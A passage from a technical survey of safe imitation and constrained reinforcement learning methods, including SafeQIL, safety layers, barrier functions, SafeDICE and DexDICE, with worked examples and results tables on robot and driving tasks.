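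Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, restrict each update instead. Their algorithm takes the step closest to the ordinary gradient step among those that should, by a cautious estimate, keep the policy within the limit. They prove that if the first policy is safe, any violation during training stays below a bound with high probability. The bound depends on the bias of the estimates and shrinks with more runs per update. The method also handles limits on the probability of a violation. Mestres and colleagues used it to train controllers for a real humanoid robot and a real drone, although their practical version did not meet all the proof's assumptions.

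### The expert's cost as the limit

Sometimes the cost is measurable but nobody has said how much of it is acceptable. A delivery vehicle's sensors report its battery level, for instance, but the learner may not know how low the battery may safely go. Shao, Varakantham and Cheng (2024), in *Imitating Cost-Constrained Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning*, use the expert's own average cost as the limit:

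$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[g(s,a)]\le\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[g(s,a)].$$

In theory, this limit does not change GAIL's ideal solution, because a policy with the expert's occupancy measure has the expert's expected cost and so already meets the limit. The limit is feasible in principle because the expert's policy satisfies it. In practice, a learner with few demonstrations cannot match the expert exactly, and the limit then favours imperfect copies with a lower cost.

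Shao and colleagues propose three algorithms. The basic one uses a multiplier, as Lagrangian GAIL does. Each iteration collects 2,000 steps of experience and trains two networks to predict the future imitation reward and the future safety cost. These predictions give each action an imitation advantage $A_r$ and a cost advantage $A_g$, which measure how much more reward or cost to expect after this action than on average. The policy update favours actions with a high $A_r-\lambda A_g$. After updating the discriminator, the algorithm changes $\lambda$ in proportion to $J-J_E$, where $J_E$ is the average cost of the demonstrations. (The printed algorithm omits the floor at zero, although the theory requires $\lambda\ge0$.)

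This multiplier can be slow to adjust. It starts at 0.01, and Shao and colleagues update it using the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.05. Because Adam rescales gradients, the multiplier usually moves by no more than about 0.05 per iteration, however large the violation, so it needs about 20 iterations to reach 1. The updates can also be noisy. Runs in these tasks normally last up to 1,000 steps, so the estimate of $J$ may come from only two runs.

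The meta-gradient variant updates the multiplier twice. It splits each batch into 70% training data and 30% validation data, performs all the updates above on the training data, and then moves $\lambda$ to reduce a second loss on the validation data:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(A_r(s,a)-\lambda\,g(s,a))^2\big].$$

Since $g$ is either 0 or 1 in the experiments, this loss is lowest when $\lambda$ equals the average imitation advantage of the unsafe steps. If unsafe steps improve imitation by 0.3 on average, the loss moves $\lambda$ towards 0.3, where the penalty just cancels the benefit. That is a sensible penalty for an unsafe step, but the formula does not contain the cost limit, so the two updates can work against each other and training can settle at a cost above or below $J_E$.

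The alternating variant has no multiplier. Each update optimizes only imitation if the policy's average cost is at or below $J_E$, and otherwise only reduces cost.

### Results on 12 tasks

Shao and colleagues tested the algorithms on six Safety Gym tasks, which combine three robots (Point, Car and Doggo) with two goals, and on six MuJoCo tasks. In Safety Gym, a step has a cost of 1 if the robot touches something unsafe. In MuJoCo, a step has a cost of 1 if a quantity such as speed or the size of the action exceeds a threshold. Each task had ten demonstrations from a policy trained with a cost constraint, and they ran each algorithm with five random seeds.

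The table shows the share of the expert's return that each method recovered, followed by the amount by which its average cost exceeded the expert's:

| Task | Expert's cost | GAIL | Lagrangian GAIL | Multiplier | Meta-gradient | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 51.1 | 95%, 7.3 | 95%, 9.0 | 94%, 9.6 | 95%, 0 | 87%, 0 |
| PointButton1 | 93.5 | 73%, 15.4 | 69%, 3.5 | 70%, 5.2 | 73%, 0.9 | 56%, 1.6 |
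| CarGoal1 | 45.2 | 74%, 20.6 | 72%, 7.3 | 76%, 1.5 | 67%, 0 | 61%, 0 |
| CarButton1 | 196.6 | 61%, 18.0 | 59%, 13.3 | 58%, 1.3 | 52%, 13.3 | 42%, 0 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 57.9 | 45%, 15.0 | 25%, 0 | 36%, 0 | 29%, 0 | 33%, 2.0 |
| DoggoButton1 | 181.7 | 41%, 11.7 | 14%, 0 | 35%, 0 | 30%, 0 | 6%, 0 |
| HalfCheetah | 547.5 | 95%, 392.1 | 52%, 1.1 | 44%, 0 | 81%, 0 | 53%, 0 |
| Hopper | 433.6 | 99%, 8.6 | 100%, 7.9 | 100%, 0 | 100%, 0.6 | 99%, 0.8 |
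| Ant | 653.2 | 96%, 242.3 | 77%, 0 | 80%, 10.6 | 86%, 0 | 78%, 4.7 |
| Swimmer | 63.8 | 95%, 8.6 | 93%, 8.0 | 95%, 0.5 | 94%, 0.4 | 87%, 0.1 |
| Walker | 130.1 | 99%, 10.2 | 99%, 7.0 | 99%, 1.3 | 99%, 2.3 | 97%, 0 |
| Humanoid | 206.6 | 123%, 73.5 | 86%, 0 | 95%, 0 | 96%, 2.9 | 82%, 0 |

GAIL exceeded the expert's cost on every task. On HalfCheetah, it recovered 95% of the return but exceeded the expert's cost by 392. The all-or-nothing cost probably contributes to the excess, because actions only slightly larger than the expert's can cross the threshold at many more steps while still looking much like the expert's to the discriminator. The meta-gradient variant had no excess cost on this task and recovered 81% of the return, compared with 44% for the basic multiplier.

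No method stayed within the cost limit on all 12 tasks. The alternating variant stayed within it on seven, the meta-gradient variant on six and the basic multiplier on five. On CarButton1, the meta-gradient variant exceeded the expert's cost by 13, or about 7%, while the basic multiplier exceeded it by only 1. The alternating variant met the limit most often but imitated the expert less well, recovering 65% of the return on average, compared with 75% for the meta-gradient variant.

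A low total cost can also be a sign of failure. Behavioural cloning stayed within the limit on Hopper and Humanoid but recovered only 16% and 32% of the return. The robots probably fell over early, which left them fewer steps in which to incur costs.

The comparison with Lagrangian GAIL provides little evidence about which cost limit works better. Shao and colleagues set its limit at 90% of the lowest cost in any demonstration, which is stricter than the average they used for their own methods. Its objective is otherwise the same as that of their basic algorithm, so it should have had lower costs. Yet on CarButton1 its cost exceeded the expert's by 13, while the basic algorithm's exceeded the expert's by only 1. The gap must come from something other than the limit, such as unstable training or different settings.

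Shao and colleagues also combine return and excess cost into a single score, but their published scores do not match the formula. For GAIL on HalfCheetah, the formula gives about 0.09, but the table lists −5.91. The separate figures for return and cost are therefore the better guide.

### Only as safe as the expert

A policy with no excess cost can still be unsafe, because the limit is set from the expert's behavior. The HalfCheetah expert crossed the threshold in more than half of its steps, and a learner that does the same fully complies with the limit. On CarButton1, the expert averaged 197 unsafe steps per run. The CVaR limit in risk-sensitive GAIL has the same weakness, since its value also comes from the expert.

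Ten demonstrations are also too few to measure rare events. If an expert crashes once in 100 runs, the demonstrations will probably contain no crash, and the limit on crashes will then be zero. But if one demonstration contains a crash, the limit allows the learner to crash in one run in ten, which is ten times as often as the expert.

A limit set in advance avoids this dependence on the expert, but someone has to know how much cost is acceptable. Both approaches also assume a known cost, whereas *OSIL* (2026) infers it from examples of undesirable behaviour.

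### A safety layer for every step

An expected-cost limit can rule out crashes entirely only if it is zero. *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* (Geiger and Straehle, 2022) instead imposes the strictest kind of limit. Let $h(s)$ be positive in a collision and zero or negative otherwise. The policy must imitate the expert as well as it can while keeping $h(s_t)\le0$ at every step.

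To enforce this, the method works out which actions are safe before the car acts. It assigns each action the value

$$w_t(s,a)=\min_{\text{own later policy}}\;\max_{\text{others' behaviour}}\;\max_{t'>t}\;h(s_{t'}).$$

An action is safe if $w_t\le0$, which means that the car can still avoid a collision afterwards even if the other drivers behave in the worst possible way. In the driving experiment, the method considers emergency braking and simple evasive manoeuvres. It calculates every position the other vehicles could reach, given bounds on their speed and acceleration, and checks whether a manoeuvre avoids them all.

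Accelerations vary continuously, so the method cannot check every one and instead divides the possible actions into small boxes and checks the centre of each. If $w_t$ cannot change by more than $L$ per unit of distance between actions, and its value at the centre is −0.5, then every action within $0.5/L$ of the centre is also safe. However, $L$ can grow exponentially with the length of the run. If the dynamics can amplify a small difference by 10% per step, the bound on $L$ is 117 times as large after 50 steps, and the boxes must be correspondingly smaller. A second version checks the corners of each box, which is rigorous if the dynamics are linear and the safety costs are convex, conditions that the driving experiment met only roughly.

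The *safety layer* is the last stage of the policy. It leaves safe actions unchanged and shifts and scales each box of unsafe actions onto the nearest safe box. Suppose actions between 0 and 1 are safe and those between 1 and 2 are not. The layer leaves 0.3 as it is and turns 1.3 into 0.3, so the final probability density at 0.3 is the sum of the original densities at 0.3 and 1.3. GAIL's policy update requires this density, and because it has an exact formula, the policy can train with the layer in place.

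Sometimes individual actions are safe but no whole box of actions is. The policy therefore always keeps one complete fallback manoeuvre that it has already checked, and carries out the next step of it when it finds no safe box. If there is a safe action at the start, the car stays safe for the rest of the run.

### Training with the layer or adding it later

Geiger and Straehle show that training an ordinary policy and adding the safety layer afterwards, though simpler, can go wrong. For example, a learner may occasionally get too close to the car in front but have learned to drop back again. The added layer forbids the approach and forces the car onto the side strip. No demonstration covers the side strip, so the learner never gets back to its lane.

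The extra cost relative to the expert can grow with the square of the run's length if the safety layer is added after training, but only linearly if the policy trains with the layer. The proof of this result assumes that the expert always acts safely, that the layer changes only actions the expert never takes, and that training brings each policy's occupancy measure equally close to the expert's.

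The experiment used drone recordings of about 1,500 vehicles on a straight stretch of motorway. The learned policy replaced one driver, and the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements. The table shows results for policies that draw actions from a normal distribution, using the version that checks the centres of the boxes:

| Method | Position error after four seconds | Crashed or left the road |
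|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 1.32 | 13% |
| Reward-augmented imitation learning | 1.35 | 22% |
| Safety layer added after training | 1.78 | 0% |
| Safety layer throughout | 1.77 | 0% |

The safety layer prevented all crashes, but the car ended up about a third further from the human driver's position than with GAIL. Training with the layer brought almost no benefit here over adding it later, perhaps because the theorem describes a worst case. With a more flexible type of policy, the errors were 1.68 with the layer throughout and 1.72 with it added later.

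Despite its penalties, reward-augmented imitation learning crashed more often than plain GAIL. Geiger and Straehle suggest that the small dataset may partly explain this. With the more flexible policy, both methods crashed in 11% of runs.

The guarantee depends on knowing how the car responds to its controls and on other drivers staying within the assumed bounds on speed and acceleration. The experiment used a simple model in which the car's acceleration determined its speed and position. Geiger and Straehle removed runs that began in an unsafe state. They also dropped other vehicles from the simulation once those vehicles were behind the car, so the 0% result does not cover being hit from behind. Calculating the safe actions took about 1.5 seconds per step on an ordinary processor, which is too slow for driving without further optimisation. The grid of boxes also becomes impractical when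 an action consists of many numbers.

### A safety margin for uncertain dynamics

Aboudonia and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning*, allow for dynamics that are only partly known. They start from a linear model,

$$x_{k+1}=Ax_k+Bu_k,$$

where $x_k$ is the state and $u_k$ the control input. The real system also has random noise and an unknown disturbance that acts through the same inputs as the controller. While the system runs, an adaptive controller estimates the disturbance and counteracts it. Under certain conditions on the model and the disturbance, the real state then stays close to the prediction: the root-mean-square distance between them is at most some radius $\rho$.

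The safe region has $m$ straight boundaries, $n_j^\top x\le e_j$, where each vector $n_j$ has length one. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan start with a chance constraint, which requires the next state to lie in the safe region with probability at least $1-\delta$. They replace it with a CVaR constraint, which is easier to optimise:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\delta\Big(\max_j\big(n_j^\top x-e_j\big)\Big)\le0.$$

The CVaR constraint is the stricter of the two, because VaR can never be larger than CVaR.

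The distribution of $x$ is unknown, so the constraint has to hold for every distribution within the radius $\rho$ of the predicted state $z$. This sounds hard to check, but it reduces to a simple condition for each boundary:

$$n_j^\top z-e_j+\rho\sqrt{m/\delta}\le0.$$

The predicted state $z$ must stay at least $\rho\sqrt{m/\delta}$ inside each of the $m$ boundaries. For a single boundary, the worst distribution leaves most of the probability at $z$ and moves a fraction $\delta$ a distance $r$ straight towards the boundary. The root-mean-square distance is then $r\sqrt\delta$, which can be at most $\rho$, so $r$ can be at most $\rho/\sqrt\delta$. With $m$ boundaries, each gets an equal share $\delta/m$ of the permitted risk, which replaces $\delta$ in this bound.

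For $\rho=0.05$, two boundaries and $\delta=0.05$, the margin is about 0.32. Quartering the permitted risk $\delta$ doubles the margin, so very small risks require large margins.

### A limit that training enforces as a penalty

The policy does not have to satisfy this condition exactly. Writing $Z_{jk}$ for the left-hand side at boundary $j$ and step $k$, Aboudonia and Hovakimyan minimise

$$\text{imitation loss}+\lambda\sum_{j,k}\max(0,\,Z_{jk}).$$

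The second term is zero when the policy keeps the full margin and grows in proportion to any shortfall. The weight $\lambda$ is fixed, unlike a Lagrange multiplier, so the best policy may still break the condition if that makes it resemble the expert more closely. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (Cao and Borrelli, 2026) replaces the penalty with separate training steps that move the policy's actions towards the safe set.

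The condition also does not cover a whole flight. Each check starts from a state in the expert's recordings and looks one step ahead, so it does not cover states that only the learner reaches. The risk $\delta$ applies to each step. If every step had an independent 5% risk of a violation, a 150-step flight would almost certainly include at least one. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan note that the check could look several steps ahead instead.

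The method was tested on a simulated drone, using ten expert trajectories of 150 points each. The expert flies in a horizontal circle with a radius of 0.8, and the safe region is $x\le0.8$ and $y\le0.8$, so the circle just touches both boundaries and an accurate copy of the expert has no margin for error. The standard policy entered the unsafe region even without disturbances. With disturbances, it strayed further from the circle, and the adaptive controller brought it closer but did not keep it out of the unsafe region. The policy trained with the safety term followed the circle where there was room and cut inside it near the boundaries.

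The results are plotted flight paths, with no count of violations to compare with $\delta$. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan also chose the radius $\rho$ empirically, because its theoretical value depends on the learned policy, and training that policy requires $\rho$. If the real disturbances push the drone further than $\rho$, the margin no longer guarantees the stated probability, even for a policy that satisfies the condition at every step.

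## Learning what is dangerous from the demonstrations

Every limit in the previous section needs a safety cost that can be written down or measured. Defining that cost can be as hard as defining the whole task. The safe distance between merging cars, for example, depends on speed, traffic and weather, and few drivers could state it as a formula. Their driving still contains evidence about it, because careful drivers avoid dangerous situations and recordings of crashes show what led to them.

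### Inferring what the expert avoided

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning assumes the task's reward is known and infers what kept the expert from earning more of it. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with two bridges. A simulator rewards a learner for reaching a goal quickly, and the quickest route crosses the lower bridge. In the real world, a lion lives on that bridge, so the expert uses the upper one. The learner has no information about the lion, but it can infer from the expert's route that something rules out the lower bridge.

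Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this reasoning into a statistical method. Let $c(\tau)$ be the known task cost of a trajectory and $F$ a set of forbidden state-action pairs. The probability that the expert produces a trajectory $\tau$ is

$$P(\tau\,|\,F)=\frac{e^{-\beta c(\tau)}}{Z_F}\ \text{ if }\tau\text{ avoids }F,\ \text{ and 0 otherwise},$$

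where $Z_F$ is the sum of $e^{-\beta c(\tau)}$ over all trajectories that avoid $F$, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the expert picks cheap ones. Forbidding a pair that the expert never uses removes trajectories from $Z_F$, which makes the demonstrations more probable. The increase is largest when the removed trajectories were cheap, so the strongest evidence comes from tempting shortcuts that the expert ignored. The algorithm starts with no constraints and repeatedly adds the one that raises the probability most. It has to stop early, because forbidding everything the expert didn't do would make the demonstrations more probable still.

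Testing one pair at a time is impractical when states and actions are continuous. Anwar and colleagues instead train a neural network $\zeta_\theta(s,a)$ that outputs a number near 1 for allowed pairs and near 0 for forbidden ones. Let $\zeta_\theta(\tau)$ be the product over all steps of a trajectory, and $g(\tau)$ the gradient of its logarithm with respect to $\theta$. The gradient of the log-likelihood is then

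$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[g(\tau)]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[g(\tau)].$$

The first term, an average over the demonstrations $\mathcal{D}$, raises $\zeta$ on the expert's trajectories. The second lowers it on the trajectories of $\pi_\theta$, the best policy under the current constraints. Training alternates between finding $\pi_\theta$, using a constrained reinforcement learning algorithm with a Lagrange multiplier, and updating the network to forbid whatever this policy does and the expert does not. On a grid, the first policy might walk straight to the goal, the second might walk around the newly forbidden cells on the wrong side, and the third might match the expert. An extra term pushes $\zeta$ towards 1 everywhere to keep the number of constraints small.

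The procedure resembles GAIL with a known reward added, but it produces constraints that other learners can use. Anwar and colleagues report that the constraints carry over to robots with different bodies and to different rewards. However, the expert's behaviour reveals a hazard only if the original reward gave the expert a reason to go near it. If a cliff lies in the opposite direction from the goal, no good policy goes near it, so the network learns nothing about it. A learner with a new goal beyond the cliff then has no warning.

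### Forbidden, or just expensive?

Suppose the direct route to a goal takes four steps and crosses a dark tile, and the expert always walks around the tile, which takes six. The tile may be forbidden, or crossing it may simply cost the expert more than two steps. With $\beta=1$ and a cost of 1 per step, the formula above gives these probabilities of walking around:

| Extra cost of the tile | One trip | Ten trips in a row |
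|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 | Less than one in a billion |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.9997 | 0.997 |
| Forbidden | 1 | 1 |

Ten trips are strong evidence that the expert dislikes the tile, but they barely distinguish an extra cost of 5 from a prohibition. The learner would need almost 9,000 trips to raise the odds of a prohibition over a cost of 10 by a factor of 20.

The difference between an extra cost and a prohibition matters once conditions change. If roadworks lengthen the detour by 20 steps, a learner that has inferred an extra cost of 5 crosses the tile, while one that has inferred a prohibition takes the detour, and never arrives if there isn't one. One demonstration under the new conditions would be far more informative than another thousand under the old ones. For example, if the expert still took the detour when it added 12 steps, an extra cost of 10 would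 give that choice a probability of only 0.12.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that many combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations. Most methods avoid the problem by taking the reward as given, so any detour the reward doesn't explain counts as evidence of a constraint. The learner's answer then comes from that assumption rather than from the expert's behaviour. A posterior over rewards, as in BROIL, could keep both explanations of the tile.

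### Making a few demonstrations count for less

With only two demonstrations, a region the expert never visited may be dangerous, or the expert may just have had no reason to go there. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lets the user choose a confidence level. It defines $\phi(\tau)$ as the fraction of people who would judge a trajectory $\tau$ safe. A neural network compares the trajectory with each demonstration and outputs fractional counts for "feasible" and "infeasible", which determine a Beta distribution for $\phi(\tau)$.

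Earlier methods use the mean of such a distribution, but this one uses a low quantile, the value that $\phi(\tau)$ exceeds with the chosen confidence. If two comparisons both point fully to "feasible", the mean is 0.75, but the value for 90% confidence is only 0.46. After 20 such comparisons, the mean is 0.95 and the value for 90% confidence is 0.90. The learner therefore starts with a strict constraint and relaxes it as evidence accumulates.

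A strict constraint also lowers the reward that the learner can earn. If the best policy under the constraint earns too little, the user concludes that there are too few demonstrations, collects more, and repeats the inference. The inferred constraint should be at least as strict as the true one, with the chosen probability. This depends on the accuracy of the network's distribution. The network learns that distribution by making the demonstrations probable, and there are no known constraints to check it against.

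### SafeQIL: penalising unfamiliar states

Some methods keep the policy close to the demonstrations while it pursues the known reward, instead of learning constraints from them. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2025) maximises the reward while limiting what is essentially the behavioural cloning loss. That loss covers only states in the demonstrations.

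Their later method, SafeQIL, also guides the policy in other states. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) also object to multiplying $\zeta$ over a whole trajectory. If each of 100 steps scores 0.99, the trajectory scores 0.37, and one very unfamiliar step gives the whole trajectory a low score even if the learner returns to safety immediately afterwards.

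SafeQIL trains a discriminator $\phi(s)$ to estimate the probability that a state comes from the demonstrations. The learner's reward for a step is then a mixture:

$$R(s,a)=\phi(s)\,r(s,a)+\big(1-\phi(s)\big)\log\phi(s).$$

In familiar states, this is close to the task reward $r$. Where $\phi$ is 0.1, it is a tenth of the task reward minus about 2.1, so a learner that has strayed earns more by going back. A value network predicts the total future reward of each action. Such networks can overestimate the value of actions they have little data on, so SafeQIL also pushes down any value in an unfamiliar state that exceeds the value at the most similar demonstrated state. (The printed formula selects the state with the lowest cosine similarity, which is the least similar one. This is presumably a slip for cosine distance.)

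Papadopoulos and Vouros collected 40 demonstrations for each of four Safety-Gymnasium tasks from people steering a simulated robot by keyboard. None of the demonstrations incurred any safety cost. The table gives average reward, then average cost, over three random seeds. For inverse constrained reinforcement learning, it shows the lower-cost of the two settings they tried. The variational version of this method infers a distribution over constraints.

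| Method | PointGoal1 | PointCircle2 | CarButton1 | CarPush2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 11.4, 0 | 24.3, 0 | 14.1, 0 | 7.5, 0 |
| Reward only | 27.5, 49 | 58.8, 392 | 19.5, 299 | 1.5, 245 |
| GAIL variant | 7.2, 45 | 11.9, 34 | 0.1, 98 | 0.8, 88 |
| Inverse constrained reinforcement learning | −0.5, 43 | 8.2, 34 | −15.8, 146 | 1.2, 179 |
| Variational version | 21.9, 63 | 26.3, 5 | −14.1, 35 | −9.1, 56 |
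| SafeQIL | 5.3, 34 | 27.1, 29 | −3.8, 70 | −0.6, 57 |

SafeQIL reduced the cost on every task by between 30% and 93% compared with training on the reward alone. But it remained far from the human standard of zero cost, and it earned a negative reward on the two car tasks, so it barely did them. On PointCircle2, the variational version had a much lower cost and nearly the same reward. On CarButton1, the standard deviation of SafeQIL's cost across seeds was 73, larger than the mean.

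In the PointGoal1 ablation, removing the upper limit on values lowered the average cost from 34 to 29 but raised the standard deviation between seeds from 3 to 14. If three seeds are enough to judge by, the limit makes training more consistent but does not make the average policy safer.

### Barrier functions inside adversarial imitation

SafeQIL and inverse constrained reinforcement learning both need the task's reward. Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*, do without it, and also without a record of the expert's actions. They start from the control barrier function, a tool from control theory. This is a function $h(s)$ that is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, and for which there is always an action that satisfies

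$$h(s')\ge(1-k)\,h(s),$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $k$ a constant between 0 and 1. With $k=0.1$, a robot at $h=1$ may drop to 0.9 in one step but no lower. It can approach the boundary only ever more slowly and never crosses it. If it starts on the unsafe side at $h=-1$, it has to climb to at least −0.9, and so on back towards safety.

Engineers normally design $h$ by hand. Vishwakarma and colleagues let adversarial imitation find it, by restricting the discriminator to the form

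$$D(s,s')=h(s')-(1-k)\,h(s).$$

Training raises $D$ on the expert's transitions and lowers it on the learner's, and a further term raises $h$ in the expert's states and lowers it in the learner's. The learner seeks transitions with a high $D$. The method therefore treats everything the expert did as safe and everything the learner did as unsafe. This is a reasonable approximation early in training, because a bad learner often ends up against a wall, where the expert never was, but it becomes less accurate later, when a learner that has found its own safe route is still treated as unsafe. The paper warns that the method can suppress safe behaviour when the demonstrations cover only a few of the possible strategies.

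The simulated test used a maze with a wall added after training. The barrier function reduced GAIL's collision rate from 20.5% to zero, although GAIL's rate varied widely between the five seeds. It also reduced the collision rate of MPAIL, an imitation method that plans several steps ahead, from 12.3% to zero, but MPAIL's average task reward fell from 0.46 to 0.34. AIRL, another adversarial method, had no collisions with or without the barrier.

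Vishwakarma and colleagues then trained policies in simulation and ran them on a small robot car, 20 times each:

| Method | Reached the goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0 | 10 |
| GAIL with barrier function | 1 | 0 |
| MPAIL | 0 | 6 |
| MPAIL with barrier function | 13 | 0 |

With the barrier function, GAIL avoided obstacles but made little progress, so MPAIL's result is much more useful. Still, twenty runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence. The classical guarantee does not apply here, because nobody has verified that the learned $h$ satisfies the barrier condition everywhere. Collisions also continued to accumulate during training, so it made sense that training took place in simulation.

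### Safe because demonstrated

A narrower approach defines safety by what the policy can handle. In *To Do or Not to Do*, Ahmed, Akash and Begum (2026) study robot arms whose policies use camera images to choose actions. They shift the demonstrated positions slightly, render what the camera would see from each new position, and keep the positions from which the goal is visible and looks familiar to the policy's image encoder. A recovery controller then makes the smallest change to each action that keeps the arm within these positions.

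This raised one policy's success rate from about 60% to 86% on a real robot arm in an uncluttered scene. But the set contains the states in which the policy is likely to succeed, and those states are not necessarily harmless. The method assumes that the demonstrated behaviour was safe, so if the demonstrator swung a knife past a bystander, it would treat the same movement as safe for the robot.

### SafeDICE: subtracting the bad behaviour

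A learner given only safe demonstrations has to guess which other behaviours are dangerous. Examples of bad behaviour show this more directly, and organisations often have some already, such as recorder data from crashed cars or chatbot replies that users have reported. *SafeDICE* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) combines a small set of labelled bad trajectories with a large unlabelled set of good and bad ones. The learner gets no rewards and cannot try out actions.

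Jang and colleagues reject the obvious approach of staying close to the unlabelled data and as far as possible from the bad data. The KL divergence used to measure distance has no upper limit, so training can keep increasing the distance from the bad data and ignore everything else.

SafeDICE subtracts instead. Let $d_P$, $d_N$ and $d_U$ be the occupancy measures, scaled to sum to one, of the good, the bad and the unlabelled data. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the unlabelled data is bad, then

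$$d_U=(1-\alpha)\,d_P+\alpha\,d_N,\qquad\text{so}\qquad d_P=\frac{d_U-\alpha\,d_N}{1-\alpha}.$$

The fraction $\alpha$ is unknown, so SafeDICE subtracts as much as it can without making any frequency negative:

$$\hat\alpha=\min_{s,a}\frac{d_U(s,a)}{d_N(s,a)}.$$

Suppose half of the unlabelled drivers are good, and each driver chooses between three following distances:

| Distance | Good drivers | Bad drivers | Unlabelled mixture | Mixture ÷ bad | Weight |
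|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 3.5 | 1.71 |
| Medium | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 1.17 | 1.14 |
| Tailgating | 0 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0 |

The smallest ratio is 0.5, which is the true fraction of bad drivers. Subtracting half of the second column from the third and doubling the result gives the good drivers' frequencies exactly. Dividing these by the mixture's frequencies gives the weight each example should have in training, shown in the last column. Medium distances keep a positive weight even though bad drivers use them too.

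The subtraction is exact here because good drivers never tailgate. In general, the estimated and true distributions differ by at most $\epsilon$ in total variation, where $\epsilon$ is the smallest value of $d_P/d_N$. The paper gives a slightly smaller bound, $\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)$, because of a sign error in its proof. If good drivers tailgate a tenth as often as bad ones, the estimate removes their tailgating as well, which does little harm.

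With real data, the algorithm has four steps:

1. Train a classifier $c(s,a)$ to distinguish labelled bad pairs from unlabelled ones. At its optimum, $1/c-1$ equals $d_U/d_N$.
2. Set $\hat\alpha$ to the smallest value of $1/c-1$ in the unlabelled data, minus a tiny constant, and compute $r=\log(\hat d_P/d_U)$ for every pair.
3. Find a function $\nu(s)$ that minimises a single convex objective. The weight of each pair is $w=\exp\big(r+\gamma\nu(s')-\nu(s)-1\big)$, where $s'$ is the next state. The function $\nu$ adjusts the weights so that visits to each state match arrivals there, the same condition as in BROIL's linear program.
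4. Clone the unlabelled data with these weights, by minimising $-\mathbb{E}_{d_U}[w\log\pi(a|s)]$.

The second step looks fragile because a minimum over a large dataset depends on a single classifier output. In the example, the classifier should score tailgating at 0.67. If it overconfidently scored one data point at 0.95, $\hat\alpha$ would drop from 0.5 to about 0.05, and the learner would copy most of the tailgating.

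### How SafeDICE was tested

Jang and colleagues tested SafeDICE on three control tasks with safety constraints (Cartpole, Walker and Quadruped) and on two Safety Gym tasks (Goal and Button). The good trajectories came from policies trained to take the safety cost into account, and the bad ones from policies trained without regard to it. The comparison methods included plain cloning of the unlabelled data and a method that learns to rank unlabelled trajectories above those labelled bad. Because some of the unlabelled trajectories are also bad, the second method learns to rank those highly too.

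The results, shown only as learning curves, are averages over five training runs with 500 test trajectories each. SafeDICE had the lowest average cost and the fewest violations. It also had the lowest CVaR for the worst tenth of runs, except on Cartpole, where all methods had a similar CVaR because some starting positions make a violation unavoidable. Returns stayed high except on Button, where the good demonstrations themselves had low returns. On Walker, SafeDICE's lead over the other methods grew as Jang and colleagues cut the number of labelled bad trajectories from 50 to 5.

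These datasets suit the method well because every unlabelled trajectory came from one of two policies, one clearly safer than the other. Human data would include many drivers whose safety falls between the two. *SafeMIL* (2025) also learns from a few labelled bad trajectories and many unlabelled ones.

### DexDICE: one careful expert and one fast one

A demonstrator who is both safe and skilled can be hard to find. Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026), in *DexDICE*, therefore use two, one who is safe but may be slow and one who performs well but may take risks. With $d_S$ for the safe expert's occupancy measure and $d_P$ now for the high-performing expert's, the learner solves

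$$\min_d\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d\,\|\,d_P)\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(s,a)=0\ \text{ wherever }\ d_S(s,a)=0.$$

The safe expert determines what is allowed, and the other expert determines how often to do it. Suppose two couriers choose between three routes:

| Route | Careful courier | Fast courier | Match both equally | DexDICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 10% | 60% | 45% | 86% |
| Long detour | 90% | 10% | 55% | 14% |
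| Railway crossing | 0% | 30% | 0% | 0% |

A learner that minimises the sum of its divergences from both couriers also learns the careful courier's habit of taking the detour. DexDICE removes the railway crossing from the fast courier's routes but otherwise keeps that courier's six-to-one preference for the main road.

The estimation again relies on unlabelled data $d_U$. One classifier estimates $d_S/d_U$ by comparing the safe demonstrations with the unlabelled data, and another estimates $d_P/d_U$ in the same way. DexDICE allows a pair if its estimated $d_S/d_U$ is above a threshold, set so that a chosen fraction $\kappa$ of the safe demonstrations falls below it. With $\kappa=0.01$, DexDICE rejects about 1% of known safe behaviour to exclude doubtful cases. The final steps are the same as in SafeDICE, except that a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ increases the weight of allowed pairs by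 a factor of $e^\lambda$.

Seo and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the ideal policy never enters the unsafe region. The proof assumes that everything the safe expert might do is safe, that the classifier's error is small enough, and that $\kappa$ is large enough to exclude the safe pairs that are hardest to distinguish from unsafe ones. The trained policy does not have this guarantee because it draws actions from a normal distribution, which gives every action some probability. Replacing each proposed action with a nearby allowed one reduces the problem, but some states may have no allowed action.

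### Results on 38 tasks and a real robot

Seo and colleagues relabelled an existing benchmark of 38 simulated tasks and gave each method ten safe and ten high-performing trajectories, plus the whole dataset without labels. A method counts as safe on a task if its average cost is within the limit. The table gives the normalised return and the number of tasks on which each method was safe. The matching method minimises the divergence from both the safe expert and the high-performing expert.

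| Tasks | Cloning the high-performing expert | Matching both experts | DexDICE |
|---|---|---|---|
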